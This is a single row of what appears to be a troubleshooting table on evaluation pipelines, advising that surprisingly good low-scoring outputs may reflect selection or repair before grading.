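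| Low-scoring outputs look surprisingly good | Selection or repair before grading | Grade a random sample from before that step |
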